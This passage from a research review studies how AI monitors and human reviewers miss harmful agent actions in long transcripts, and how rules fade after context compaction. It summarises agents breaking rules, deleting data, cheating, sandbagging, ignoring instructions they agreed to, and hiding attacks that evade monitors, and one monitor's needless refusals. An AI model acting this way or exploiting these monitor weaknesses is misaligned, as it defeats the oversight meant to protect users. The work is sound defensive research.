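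Participants also noticed that the medicine's effect had changed, although their memories of individual events barely reflected it. The extra chance of the side effect with the medicine actually differed by 0.67 between the two halves. The difference calculated from what participants remembered of each event was 0.17 in the fast version and 0.04 in the slow one. They must have kept a running impression that didn't depend on recalling particular events.

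The evidence for recency is modest. The difference in judgements between the fast and slow versions wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. Participants also predicted the side effect at every event, and Rottman and Zhang note that repeated judgements tend to produce recency, while a single final judgement tends to produce averaging or primacy. But the repeated judgements can't explain why memory and judgement followed different patterns, and that result matters more for reviewers. A reviewer's impression that "the agent behaved well" may be a poor guide to what they would find if they reread particular steps.

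### What carries over to agent transcripts

A reviewer's memory of a coherent transcript probably won't follow Murdock's curve. An event's importance to the main task is likely to predict recall better than its position does. The word-list theories may apply more closely to transcripts that lack a clear story, such as those of an agent that makes hundreds of similar edits or constantly switches between unrelated jobs.

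Reviewers may more plausibly show a recency effect in their verdict, giving too much weight to later steps, especially when a bad action comes early and the agent then does a lot of good work. The risk depends on what they have to decide. Later good steps can make up for an earlier bad one in a rating of overall trust, which is a kind of average, but they don't change whether the agent did something forbidden, such as an unauthorised deletion. Asking reviewers whether the agent did anything forbidden, and asking them to list every violation before they rate the run, should reduce the effect of order, though nobody seems to have tested this on transcripts.

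The missing experiment would put the same harmful action early, in the middle or late in otherwise identical transcripts, and assign reviewers to them at random. Reviewers would have to respond to every page, so that researchers could distinguish an action the reviewer forgot from one that was never on the screen. Half the reviewers would rate their trust as they read, and the other half only at the end. Everyone would then give a verdict, recall what the agent had done, and distinguish real steps from invented ones.

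If verdicts depend on memory, most reviewers who miss the violation should be unable to recall the action. If they depend on belief adjustment instead, some reviewers will recall the action and still rate the run as trustworthy because so much good work followed. Researchers could fit SIMPLE and retrieved-context theory to the recall data and the belief-adjustment model to the ratings, then see which predicts verdicts on new transcripts. The study would need to be much larger than most research on human oversight of agents. It would need about 170 reviewers for each position to have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 50% to 35%.

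## Reading a long transcript in parts

Monitors miss more harm when hundreds of thousands of tokens surround it, so developers have tried changing how monitors read transcripts. Some methods keep the transcript whole and add checks or reminders, while others give the monitor less text at a time.

| Method | What the monitor reads | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated checks | The transcript so far, again and again during the run | A verdict at each check | A late action still has a long history before it |
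| Reminders | The whole transcript, with the task restated after each tool call | One verdict | Subtle actions |
| Chunking | One stretch of the transcript at a time | A score per chunk, often combined by taking the highest | Harm that spans several chunks |
| Ledger | The whole transcript in the first stage, only the extracted facts in the second | A list of facts, then a score | Facts that the first stage omits |

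### Checking as the run grows

Martin and Roger cut transcripts off after each of the agent's actions and gave the monitor everything up to that point. The monitor could then judge each action when it was the most recent one. To save money, they also tried checking after only some of the actions, and found that more frequent checks helped.

Frequent checks during a run remove the text after an action but not the text before it. An action at step 900 still has 899 steps before it, and Martin and Roger's monitors missed more harm even when all the added work came before the harm. Frequent checks should therefore help most with actions early in a run. They also give the developer a chance to stop the agent before it does more damage.

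Rereading a transcript from the start at every check takes a lot of computation. For a run of 1,000 steps with 500 tokens each, one reading takes 500,000 tokens. Checking after every hundredth step takes 2.75 million in total, and checking after every step takes about 250 million. Most of this is text the monitor has already processed. Because of the causal mask, later tokens never change the representations of earlier ones, so a server can store its earlier work and process only the new tokens, which is called prefix caching. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, measured its effect on 96 agent runs averaging 12,430 tokens. Caching reduced the time needed to check every action by a factor of 3.7 for a monitor with 27 billion parameters and 1.9 for one with 4 billion.

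Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. Ferrao and Kumar point out that in coding tools that check actions before they run, a false alarm blocks a harmless action, and repeated false alarms halt the agent until the user responds.

### Reminders and extra training

Monitors could identify obvious harmful actions at the very end of a transcript, so Martin and Roger also tried leaving the transcript whole and inserting a reminder after each tool call to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped monitors find obvious actions, but not the subtler MonitorBench attacks when 300,000 tokens of harmless work came before and after.

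Reminders may work because position encodings tend to favour nearby tokens, so a reminder's representation could pick up evidence from the action just before it. Martin and Roger didn't test this explanation. It would fit the failure of reminders on subtle actions, since a reminder to look for harm doesn't make harm easier to recognise.

They also tried to improve the monitor by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on inputs of 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with one-line attacks inserted greatly improved detection of very similar attacks but brought no statistically significant gain on MonitorBench runs that came after long harmless work. Training instead on artificial records, such as a company's spending log with rules about who needed approval, helped slightly with obvious attacks but made results on the MonitorBench runs worse. Adding more varied logs didn't help.

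If training demands cause the dip in the middle, better training should reduce it. These results don't rule that out, because the training inputs were much shorter than the longest test transcripts. But they show that a monitor can learn to spot out-of-place commands without getting better at noticing harm in general.

### Splitting the transcript into chunks

A small test of chunking used 553 transcripts from MALT, a collection of agent runs published by the evaluation group METR. Of these, 293 were harmless and 260 came from sandbagging categories, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. None was longer than 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 mini gave a deception score from 0 to 100, either to the whole transcript or to each chunk of 20 consecutive messages. The highest chunk score counted as the transcript's score, and the threshold for flagging was 50.

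| Behaviour | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of a problem | About 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refusing in various ways | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | Slight improvement |
| Reasoning about unnecessary aspects of the task (53 transcripts) | None |
| Giving up despite having resources left (17 transcripts) | None |

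Chunking did worse on only one transcript. The gains are notable because GPT-4.1 mini has a million-token context window and had found every planted fact in OpenAI's needle tests. Chunking may have helped because the deception was concentrated in a few messages, but the test didn't measure this.

The method made little difference in the last two rows, where both versions of the monitor gave the transcripts scores near zero. The monitor apparently didn't classify the behaviour as deceptive at any length. Most of the sandbagging also came from models instructed to do it, so natural cases may be harder to catch.

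GPT-4.1 mini is an old model, and newer ones may gain less from chunking. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on a range of tasks with inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. Between 128,000 and one million tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 5 to 15 points, while GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points to 5.8. Developers have much more reason to split transcripts if their monitor's performance drops as sharply with length as GLM-4.7's did.

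### The cost in false alarms

Taking the highest score means that a single mistaken chunk is enough to flag a harmless transcript. If each chunk has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the chunks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* chunks is

$$1 - 0.99^{k}$$

The chance of a false alarm on a harmless transcript is about 18% for 20 chunks and 39% for 50. If one transcript in a thousand is harmful and each has 20 chunks, a reviewer would get roughly 180 false alarms for each real case. People tend to miss rare targets in this kind of work.

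Martin and Roger kept false alarms to 2% of transcripts. A monitor that reads a transcript in 20 chunks can match that only if its false alarm rate per chunk is at most about 0.1%, which requires a higher threshold for flagging a chunk. If suspicion scores follow bell curves and harmful chunks average three standard deviations higher, the monitor would catch 83% of harmful chunks with a 2% false alarm rate per chunk, but only 47% with a rate of 0.1%. Chunking therefore helps only if the shorter input improves the monitor's judgement enough to make up for the harmful chunks that the stricter threshold misses.

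Chunks of a real transcript aren't independent. An unusual but harmless project may look suspicious throughout, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer transcripts. In the MALT test, all the chunked monitor's errors were misses, so it flagged none of the 293 harmless transcripts. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1% of transcripts.

### Harm that spans several chunks

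An agent might write a script at step 50, make it executable at step 400 and run it at step 900. Each step looks ordinary in isolation, and no monitor that reads 20 messages at a time ever sees two of them together. If chunk boundaries fall at random, the chance that two steps *d* messages apart land in the same chunk of *L* messages is

$$1 - \frac{d}{L} \quad \text{if } d < L, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

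When a transcript is split into 20-message chunks, two steps five messages apart land in different chunks a quarter of the time, and steps 20 or more messages apart always do. Overlapping the chunks by half keeps together any two steps no more than ten messages apart, but roughly doubles the number of chunks. Steps hundreds of messages apart still land in different chunks.

A careless cut can separate a command from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a system for judging the quality of agent runs that cuts only at safe points, such as after a tool result or at a new user instruction, and never between a tool call and its result. The system also carries a running memory from one part to the next, which could connect distant steps if the memory keeps the right details.

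Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which splitting a task can lose accuracy. The share of the ideal score that remains is

$$\rho = \rho_{task} \times \rho_{merge} \times \rho_{model}$$

Here $\rho_{task}$ is the share of the ideal score that remains after splitting even if every model does its part perfectly, $\rho_{merge}$ reflects errors in combining the results, and $\rho_{model}$ reflects errors within chunks. If the three are 90%, 95% and 80%, the system keeps 68% of the ideal score. A better monitor can raise $\rho_{model}$ but not $\rho_{task}$. In the experiments, weaker models that read chunks often outperformed GPT-4o reading a long input at once, except where the task depended heavily on combining information from different chunks.

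The instructions for each chunk also have to differ from the overall question. For example, to find the second smallest number in a long list, each model must return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the two smallest overall could be in the same chunk. Similarly, models asked whether their chunks contain harm will miss the script that the agent wrote, prepared and ran at different times. If each model instead listed the files the agent created, changed or ran, a later stage could connect the entries.

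### Extracting the facts and then judging them

Such a list is a simple ledger. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested a ledger method with seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5. In every transcript, an agent had to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed her friends and pay them. The researchers added harmless email and file searches to produce six length groups, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They placed one of four violations at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position, and made matching harmless versions.

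| Violation | Example | What the ledger records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | The agent pays an email address one letter different from the right one | The payment task and the exact address |
| Wrong person | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, whom a file identifies as Jake, but the agent pays Olivia | The role, the person who holds it and the person paid |
| Split payment | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of one forbidden payment of $9,500 | Every payment in the group |
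| Broken restriction | The user allows payments only for the resort, but the agent uses the dining budget | The restriction and what the agent did |

A standard monitor read the whole transcript and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. With the ledger method, one model read the transcript and extracted the facts, and a second model gave the rating after seeing only those facts. Yang and colleagues compared the methods by their suspicion gap:

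$$\Delta = \text{mean score of harmful runs} - \text{mean score of harmless runs}$$

If harmful runs have an average suspicion score of 3.9 and harmless runs 2.2, the gap is 1.7. A gap near zero means that the monitor's scores don't separate harmful runs from harmless ones, whether the scores are all high or all low.

For the standard monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to about zero in transcripts above 50,000 tokens. The decline was steepest for wrong recipients and split payments. The monitor distinguished the other two violations poorly at every length. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most types of violation, even in the longest transcripts. The ledger helped all seven models with broken restrictions, but Haiku 3.5, the weakest, gained little on the more complex violations.

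Asking for the ledger as a neutral log extraction also avoided refusals. When used as a standard monitor, Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any split-payment transcript below 40,000 tokens and most of the longer ones. It often seemed to treat the job as a request to help with money laundering. However, the second model sometimes gave a low score because the list of payments was neutral.

The gains may not come mainly from separating facts from judgement. Each ledger prompt named the check to make, and three of the four required a pass or fail verdict from the first model. The second model's instructions then assigned a score of 1 to a pass and 4 or 5 to a fail. In those cases the first model did much of the judging, with the full transcript in its context window. The standard monitor had only general instructions, under which actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious in themselves.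 That could explain why it did badly on two types of violation even in short transcripts.

Xu's two-line exchanges showed that naming the check can greatly improve accuracy even when the text is already short. A fair test of the ledger would compare it with a monitor given the full transcript and the same specific instructions. Without that comparison, the results show that the ledger and specific instructions work together, but not how much the ledger contributes. In real use, developers also wouldn't know which violation to look for, so they would need ledger prompts for every kind of harm they could think of.

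### Keeping the ledger accurate

A ledger can fail when a model has to keep it up to date. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested this on logs in which permissions are granted, withdrawn, restored or allowed to expire. A model had to decide whether a service had permission to act at the end of the log. The logs came in pairs that differed only in the order of the deciding events or in one detail of them, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows Qwen 2.5 14B's results after 256 events.

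| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reading the full log | 48% |
| Rewriting its own ledger every 16 events | About 50% |
| Extracting each update separately, then applying the updates itself | 59% |
| Extracting each update separately, with ordinary code applying them | 80% |

The model's own ledgers failed even though they used an average of only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. Only 8 of the 80 final ledgers mentioned the permission in question, because the model had deleted entries that seemed inactive. Yet when it read one line at a time, it interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly. A developer should therefore have the model read events and, where the rules are exact, use code to keep the ledger.

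Keeping only the most alarming lines is not a safe shortcut. A withdrawal looks the same whether or not a later grant has replaced it. Guo and Guo proved that if a system keeps *b* lines out of *m* events about one permission, and chooses them without regard to order, its average error on the hardest pairs of logs is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{m-1}$$

With 21 events and two lines kept, that is 40%. The limit doesn't apply to a model that reads the whole log in order, and stronger models can do this for longer. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was right 95% of the time after 256 events and 87% after 1,024. With an accurate record of the current permissions, it was right 99% of the time after 1,024 events. How long a log must be before a ledger is worthwhile therefore depends on the monitor.

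A search can also replace a ledger if the question is known. When Guo and Guo selected the log lines that the answer depended on, accuracy after 256 events matched accuracy with the code-maintained ledger. A monitor could first find a suspicious action, then search the full transcript for everything that affects whether the agent had permission for it.

### Finding the evidence is only half the job

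The judge in Yang and colleagues' method can't check the ledger against the transcript. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used a related method that keeps the original evidence. One model reads the transcript and selects suspicious steps, and another scores those steps with their full tool calls and results. The researchers limited false alarms to 5% and tested six inexpensive monitors on 1,037 transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 hid an attack in ordinary system administration.

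Claude Opus 5 then classified 1,200 of the failures. The monitor missed the attack entirely in 621 of them and found only part of it in 34. In the other 545, nearly half, it found the evidence but misjudged it. It described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation in 273 of these, and recognised the attack but gave it too low a score in 272.

The researchers also added notes to the transcripts, mostly using ordinary code. The notes linked steps that used the same file, flagged commands that matched known security risks, and compared the agent's actions with what the user had allowed. The links help against attacks spread over many steps because they connect the step that writes a file to the step that runs it, however far apart they are. The notes corrected 24% of the complete misses, but even the monitor with the highest detection rate caught only 51.8% of the attacks.

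Using a better model as the judge helped more than using it to select the steps. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the system with notes detected 18% of the attacks in a smaller sample. Detection rose to 21% when GPT-5.4 mini only selected the steps, 35% when it was only the judge, and 43% when it did both.

### What memory theory adds

Memory theories would have suggested frequent checks. Glanzer and Cunitz's participants remembered the last words well when they were tested before the counting, and a monitor has the same advantage when it checks each action immediately. Two-store theory would also have suggested reminders, which resemble rehearsal because they repeat the task throughout the transcript. Retrieved-context theory gives some guidance on where to split the transcript, since people connect items within a group more strongly than items across a boundary. But a similar rule follows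 from the need to keep a command with its result, which doesn't depend on any theory of memory.

The observation that models judge short inputs better than long ones is enough to justify chunking and ledgers. The hard part of both methods is connecting distant steps, where memory theory is less helpful. A monitor guided by retrieved-context theory would check the steps just before and after a suspicious command, but the step that explains the command may be hundreds of calls away and share only a file name with it.

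An experiment by Guo and Guo also favours the simpler explanation. Increasing the number of updates to the relevant permission from 3 to 17 barely changed how well two Qwen models distinguished permitted cases from forbidden ones. The models did clearly worse when there were more events about other permissions, and when the log was longer. If records competed mainly because they matched the same cue, the extra updates to the relevant permission should have reduced performance the most. However, the other events were similar in form, so competition between similar records could still account for part of the decline.

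Input length can't fully explain the misses either, because Martin and Roger's monitors did worst on actions in the middle even when the amount of text stayed the same. A developer who can run only a few checks therefore has a reason to schedule them right after the riskiest commands, such as deletions and uploads, instead of at equal intervals.

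## Where to place safety-critical information

Developers often can't shorten a transcript, but they can usually choose where to put the most important text. For safety, that text is the rule the agent must follow, any step that may have broken it, and the evidence that settles whether it did. The best place for each depends on the reader. An agent needs the rule when it chooses its next action, a monitor needs it when giving a verdict, and a reviewer needs it before starting to read.

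### Rules that stay in the agent's context

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context window or one that compaction has removed. Only the first kind of failure can be a position effect, because a removed rule has no position in the context.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well models follow a rule as a run gets longer, with the rule still in context. The models investigated a simulated server failure. At the second turn they read a file with eight formatting rules, and at a later turn they had to write a long report that all eight applied to. The table shows how often four models obeyed the rule against bullet points, with 30 trials or slightly fewer in each cell.

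| Model | Report at turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral still put a required incident number in every report, and Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. These trials are thin evidence for such a general claim. The other four prohibitions mostly held, although Mistral obeyed the ban on code blocks only 53% of the time by turn 25. A model that writes the incident number in each reply also adds fresh copies of it to the context, while avoiding bullet points adds no reminder of that rule. The rules always came at turn 2, so the experiment varied the length of the run but not the position of the rules.

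Unrelated text near the start can also make a model less likely to follow a rule. When Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of definitions for tools the task didn't need, Qwen's compliance at turn 5 was 10% instead of 60%, and Mistral's was 50% instead of 73%.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether a rule's position in a file affects how often a coding agent follows it. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions, CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. McMillan added a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a certain comment, and put it at one of five places in a 250-line CLAUDE.md. The agent followed the rule in 67.7% of functions when it was near the top, 64.0% when it was in the middle and 61.8% when it was on the last line. These differences could be due to chance, and the experiment would probably have missed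 a true difference of less than about six percentage points. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list and how often models followed it.

A 250-line file is a tiny part of a long run, so all five places were close to the start of the transcript. Developers probably don't need to worry about the order of rules within the file, but the result doesn't show whether the rules would work better later in the run.

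Compliance depended more on how much the agent had already written. The odds that the agent added the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, compliance would drop from 75% to 56% after 15 more functions. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied by task. One task showed no steady decline, while in another the odds fell by 17% per function. The rule was also a requirement, and Gamage expects requirements to persist.

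Agents also ignore rules they have only just received. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a user told models to open each file individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials and then used a shortcut in every one. The wording of the instruction explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did. The models are old and the study comes from a single researcher, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if an agent disregards an instruction from the previous message, moving it closer won't help.

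### Start, end or next to the action

Many developers put rules in the system prompt, the block of text before the first user message. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with 160 rules placed either there or in the user's message. The user's message worked better for Claude Haiku, by 6.6 points, and for one Qwen model. The system prompt worked better for Gemini Flash, by 8.7 points, and slightly better for another Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Developers therefore have to test both placements on the model they use.

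When instructions conflict, models tend to follow the later one. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put conflicting instructions inside realistic text, including a developer's prompt, a user's request and a file the agent opened. In 25 of 26 combinations of model and mode, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time. A contradictory line in a file the agent opens at step 300 may therefore override a rule from the opening message.

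This recency effect suggests restating a rule just before it applies. In *MGAL* (2026), models choosing the missing sentences in a long document also did better when the instructions were closer to the gap. *ReCAP* (2025), a planning system for agents, repeats its full rules every ten model calls. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance falls below half, which would be about every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, but reports no test of this.

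Some rules can't be applied until the agent has looked something up. For example, an agent with a limit on refunds has to know the price first. *Decision Context* (2026) therefore suggests adding such rules between tool calls, once the data show that they apply.

The evidence is better for giving feedback on the action itself. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used a second model to check an airline service agent's conduct against company policy and tell it what to correct. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points across three models. In *AgentLTL* (2026), software blocked tool calls that broke a rule and warned the agent. When the rule concerned the order or number of calls, agents repeated the blocked call less than 1.1% of the time. The warnings also added about six calls per run for one model and ten for another.

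Both methods put the rule at the end of the context at the moment it applies. They also detect the violation, so we can't attribute the gains to placement alone.

### Rules that compaction removes

After compaction, the agent's behaviour depends on what the summary kept. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, some harmless work and then a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a document outside the company. Without the rule, the models carried out the requested action in 47% of trials. With the rule in context they never did, but after one compaction they did so in 30% of trials, so a single summary removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

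The models broke the rule because the summaries had left it out. An independent model judged whether each summary had kept the rule, and the violation rate was 38% when it was missing and 0% when it was kept. Chen also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when it was missing and never when it was restored. Chen made the summaries very short on purpose, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

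In a test with three models, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message at the start of the context, but only because the software kept that message in full. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a stored memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of failure in one experiment. An agent had to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission before deleting any. Before compaction, it deleted none in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the total fell from 30 sessions to 13. In those 13, the agent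 broke a rule stated in a very recent message, so neither removal nor distance can explain the failure.

A rule's position can affect whether a summary keeps it. Wang and colleagues put a rule in the first, middle or latest user message of a 100,000-token history. In most tests, the summaries kept later rules more often, without the U-shaped curve of the lost-in-the-middle effect. They suggest that later rules benefit from being closer to the request for a summary, which comes right after the history. When they halved the history, the summaries kept more rules from the start and middle but no more from the end, as this explanation predicts. However, the pattern did not hold for histories full of tool calls, which are the most like an agent's transcript.

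*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether rules survived repeated compactions. Agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software's instructions explicitly said to keep constraints. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that is dropped does not return. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

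Summaries lose fewer rules in everyday use, but they are more likely to lose the ones that matter most for safety. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or touch. An agent can work out what it is building from its files, but those files seldom record what it must leave alone. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of rules survived on average. Their main tests inserted a rule into an unrelated history and mostly used smaller models, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

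Lost rules don't explain all misconduct either. Where agents cheated in the program-building task, they began before the first compaction.

The remedy is to keep rules out of the summary and add them back word for word. When Chen did this after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect rules from the user's messages and attach the list to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%.

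### The policy and the question for a monitor

A monitor needs a policy that describes what to flag and a question that asks for a verdict. With a causal mask, the monitor can use the policy while it processes each step only if the policy comes before the transcript. But a policy that appears only at the start may be half a million tokens away when the monitor gives its verdict. Putting the policy at both ends avoids both problems and adds very little text.

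The closest experiments use short questions. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, asked seven models 300 medical questions and told them to reason through eight fixed steps. This instruction appeared in the system message, before the question, after it, or in several of these places.

| Place of the instruction | Answers that completed all eight steps | Correct answers |
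|---|---|---|
| System message | 88.8% | 60.4% |
| Before the question | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| System message and before | 91.5% | 60.3% |
| System message and after | 94.5% | 60.6% |
| Before and after | 93.5% | 59.7% |
| All three | 93.2% | 60.1% |

A second copy made the models slightly more likely to follow the procedure, but no more likely to answer correctly. Putting the only copy last had no general advantage. In 20 of 30 pairs of answers where the automatic check had found an improvement in following the procedure, a person who didn't know which answer was which saw no difference.

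In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt so that the second copy could draw on all of the first. Without reasoning, this improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at naming the 25th person in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. With reasoning, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one, perhaps because models that reason often restate the request themselves. Repeating a 500,000-token transcript would double its length and might not fit in the context window, so for a monitor it is more practical to repeat only the policy.

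AI developers give inconsistent advice on where to put instructions in a long prompt. McMillan reports that Anthropic recommends the end. OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-4.1, now an old model, recommended both the start and the end, or just the start if there was room for only one copy.

This evidence suggests that the best layout puts the policy first, then the transcript, then a short restatement of the policy with the question. This is an inference from short prompts. Even with instructions at both ends, Martin and Roger's monitors missed many harmful actions, though the study didn't compare this layout with others.

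There are two further reasons to put the question last. A transcript can contain text that reads like an instruction, such as a note that a deletion "has already been approved", and models tend to follow the later of two conflicting instructions, so the developer's words should come after the agent's. Putting the question last is also cheaper, because prefix caching lets a developer ask a new question without reprocessing the transcript, whereas changing the policy at the start means processing everything again.

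### What a reviewer should see first

People are more likely to follow warnings that come early. In a 1987 study by Michael Wogalter and colleagues, people following written instructions for a chemistry task were more likely to put on protective equipment if the warning came before the instructions than if it came after them. This may be largely because someone who starts work while reading can reach a final warning too late. The result therefore applies most directly to a reader who is about to act, such as an agent. For reviewers, the reason to put the rule first is that they can check every step against it as they read.

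Showing reviewers the riskiest steps first may also help. In code review, people found a subtle defect more often in the first file than in the last. A monitor's suspicion scores could set the order. We have not yet found a study that tests this on transcripts, and it probably has two drawbacks.

Sorting steps by risk hides the order in which they happened, and whether an action was allowed can depend on that order. Each flagged step should therefore keep its step number and appear with the steps around it and the most recent message about permission.

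The other drawback of sorting by risk is that if the monitor wrongly gives a harmful step a low score, the step moves to the end of the list, where a tired reviewer is least likely to look. Placing a few randomly chosen low-scoring steps near the top would give reviewers some chance of catching such mistakes, though this is also untested.

A summary at the top carries a similar danger. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants looked beyond the agent's answer only if it seemed wrong, and a plausible summary could have the same effect. The agent's account of its work should therefore come after the evidence. Any summary above the evidence should show the reviewer where to look, without a verdict, as in "Step 500 changed a table on server A, and the first message forbids changes to server A." A summary like "One minor issue, since resolved" gives the reviewer a reason to skip the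 evidence.

### One breach in a thousand steps

Suppose a coding agent works for 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each. The user's first message says to change only the test copy of a database and never the production database, which holds the company's live data. At step 140, the agent opens a settings file in which the name "default" refers to the production server. The software compacts the context at step 400. At step 500, the agent runs a script that alters a table on "default", as it has done many times on the test copy. The output at step 501 includes the name of the production server. The agent carries on, and its final report correctly says that the work is finished and all tests pass.

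To notice the breach, a reader has to combine the rule in the first message with the settings file and the command, or else recognise the server's name in the output. A monitor that reads 20 messages at a time would see the command and its output but not the rule or the settings file. The final report contains no false statement for a reviewer to catch.

| Reader | The rule | The command at step 500 | The evidence |
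|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | In the system message or a protected list, and again whenever a command would change a database | Held until a check has finished | The server that "default" refers to, shown with the rule |
| Monitor | Before the transcript, and again with the question after it | At the end of the input, in a check made right after the command | The lines from steps 140 and 501, copied next to the command |
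| Reviewer | At the top of the first screen | Directly below the rule, with the steps around it | Beside the command, with links to the full transcript, and the final report last |

The agent is at particular risk here because its rule came in a user's message and the breach follows a compaction. One of Chen's tasks involved production data, and compaction raised violations by only 14 points in that task, compared with about 50 for company-specific rules such as a spending limit. Models often refuse to destroy production data even without a rule. But the request in Chen's task made the danger plain, whereas the command in this example names only "default", so the model may not recognize the danger and refuse on its own.

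The support for these placements varies, and for reviewers none of it comes from transcripts.

| Recommendation | Reader | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rules in a message or list that compaction can't change | Agent | Tested on agents |
| Return the rule when an action breaks it | Agent | Tested on agents, together with the check itself |
| Repeat the rules at regular intervals | Agent | Inferred from tests of later instructions |
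| Put the policy before the transcript and again after it | Monitor | Inferred from models answering short questions |
| Check soon after an action | Monitor | Tested on monitors, but not with checks timed to risky commands |
| Link the command to related steps | Monitor | Tested on monitors, together with other notes |
| Show the rule before the steps | Reviewer | Inferred from people following instructions |
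| Show the riskiest steps first | Reviewer | Inferred from code review |
| Show the agent's final report last | Reviewer | Untested |

### What permissions make unnecessary

If the agent's password works only on the test copy, the command at step 500 fails whether or not the summary kept the rule, and wherever the rule appeared in the context. The developer no longer has to rely on the agent to remember the rule, or on a monitor to notice the change in time, to protect the data.

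The same approach works for robots. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), an agent steers a robot arm around an obstacle over hundreds of steps. The safety tools store the obstacle's location outside the conversation and check each route before the arm moves, so a longer context can't weaken the check. Removing tools can also help. When Shin removed the ones that allowed the shortcut, compliance with the instruction to open files individually rose from 0% to 75%.

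Permissions can't replace every rule, so where a rule is placed still matters. Software can block access to a server, but it can't easily enforce an instruction to ask before changing the design or to report failures honestly. Some agents also need access to production data to do their job, and a developer can set permissions wrongly.

The rule should stay in the agent's context even with a block in place. An agent that sees only an error message may treat it as a fault to work around and look for another password. The failed command is also worth reviewing because it shows what the agent would have done without the block. Ordinary code can find it anywhere in the transcript by searching for the error.
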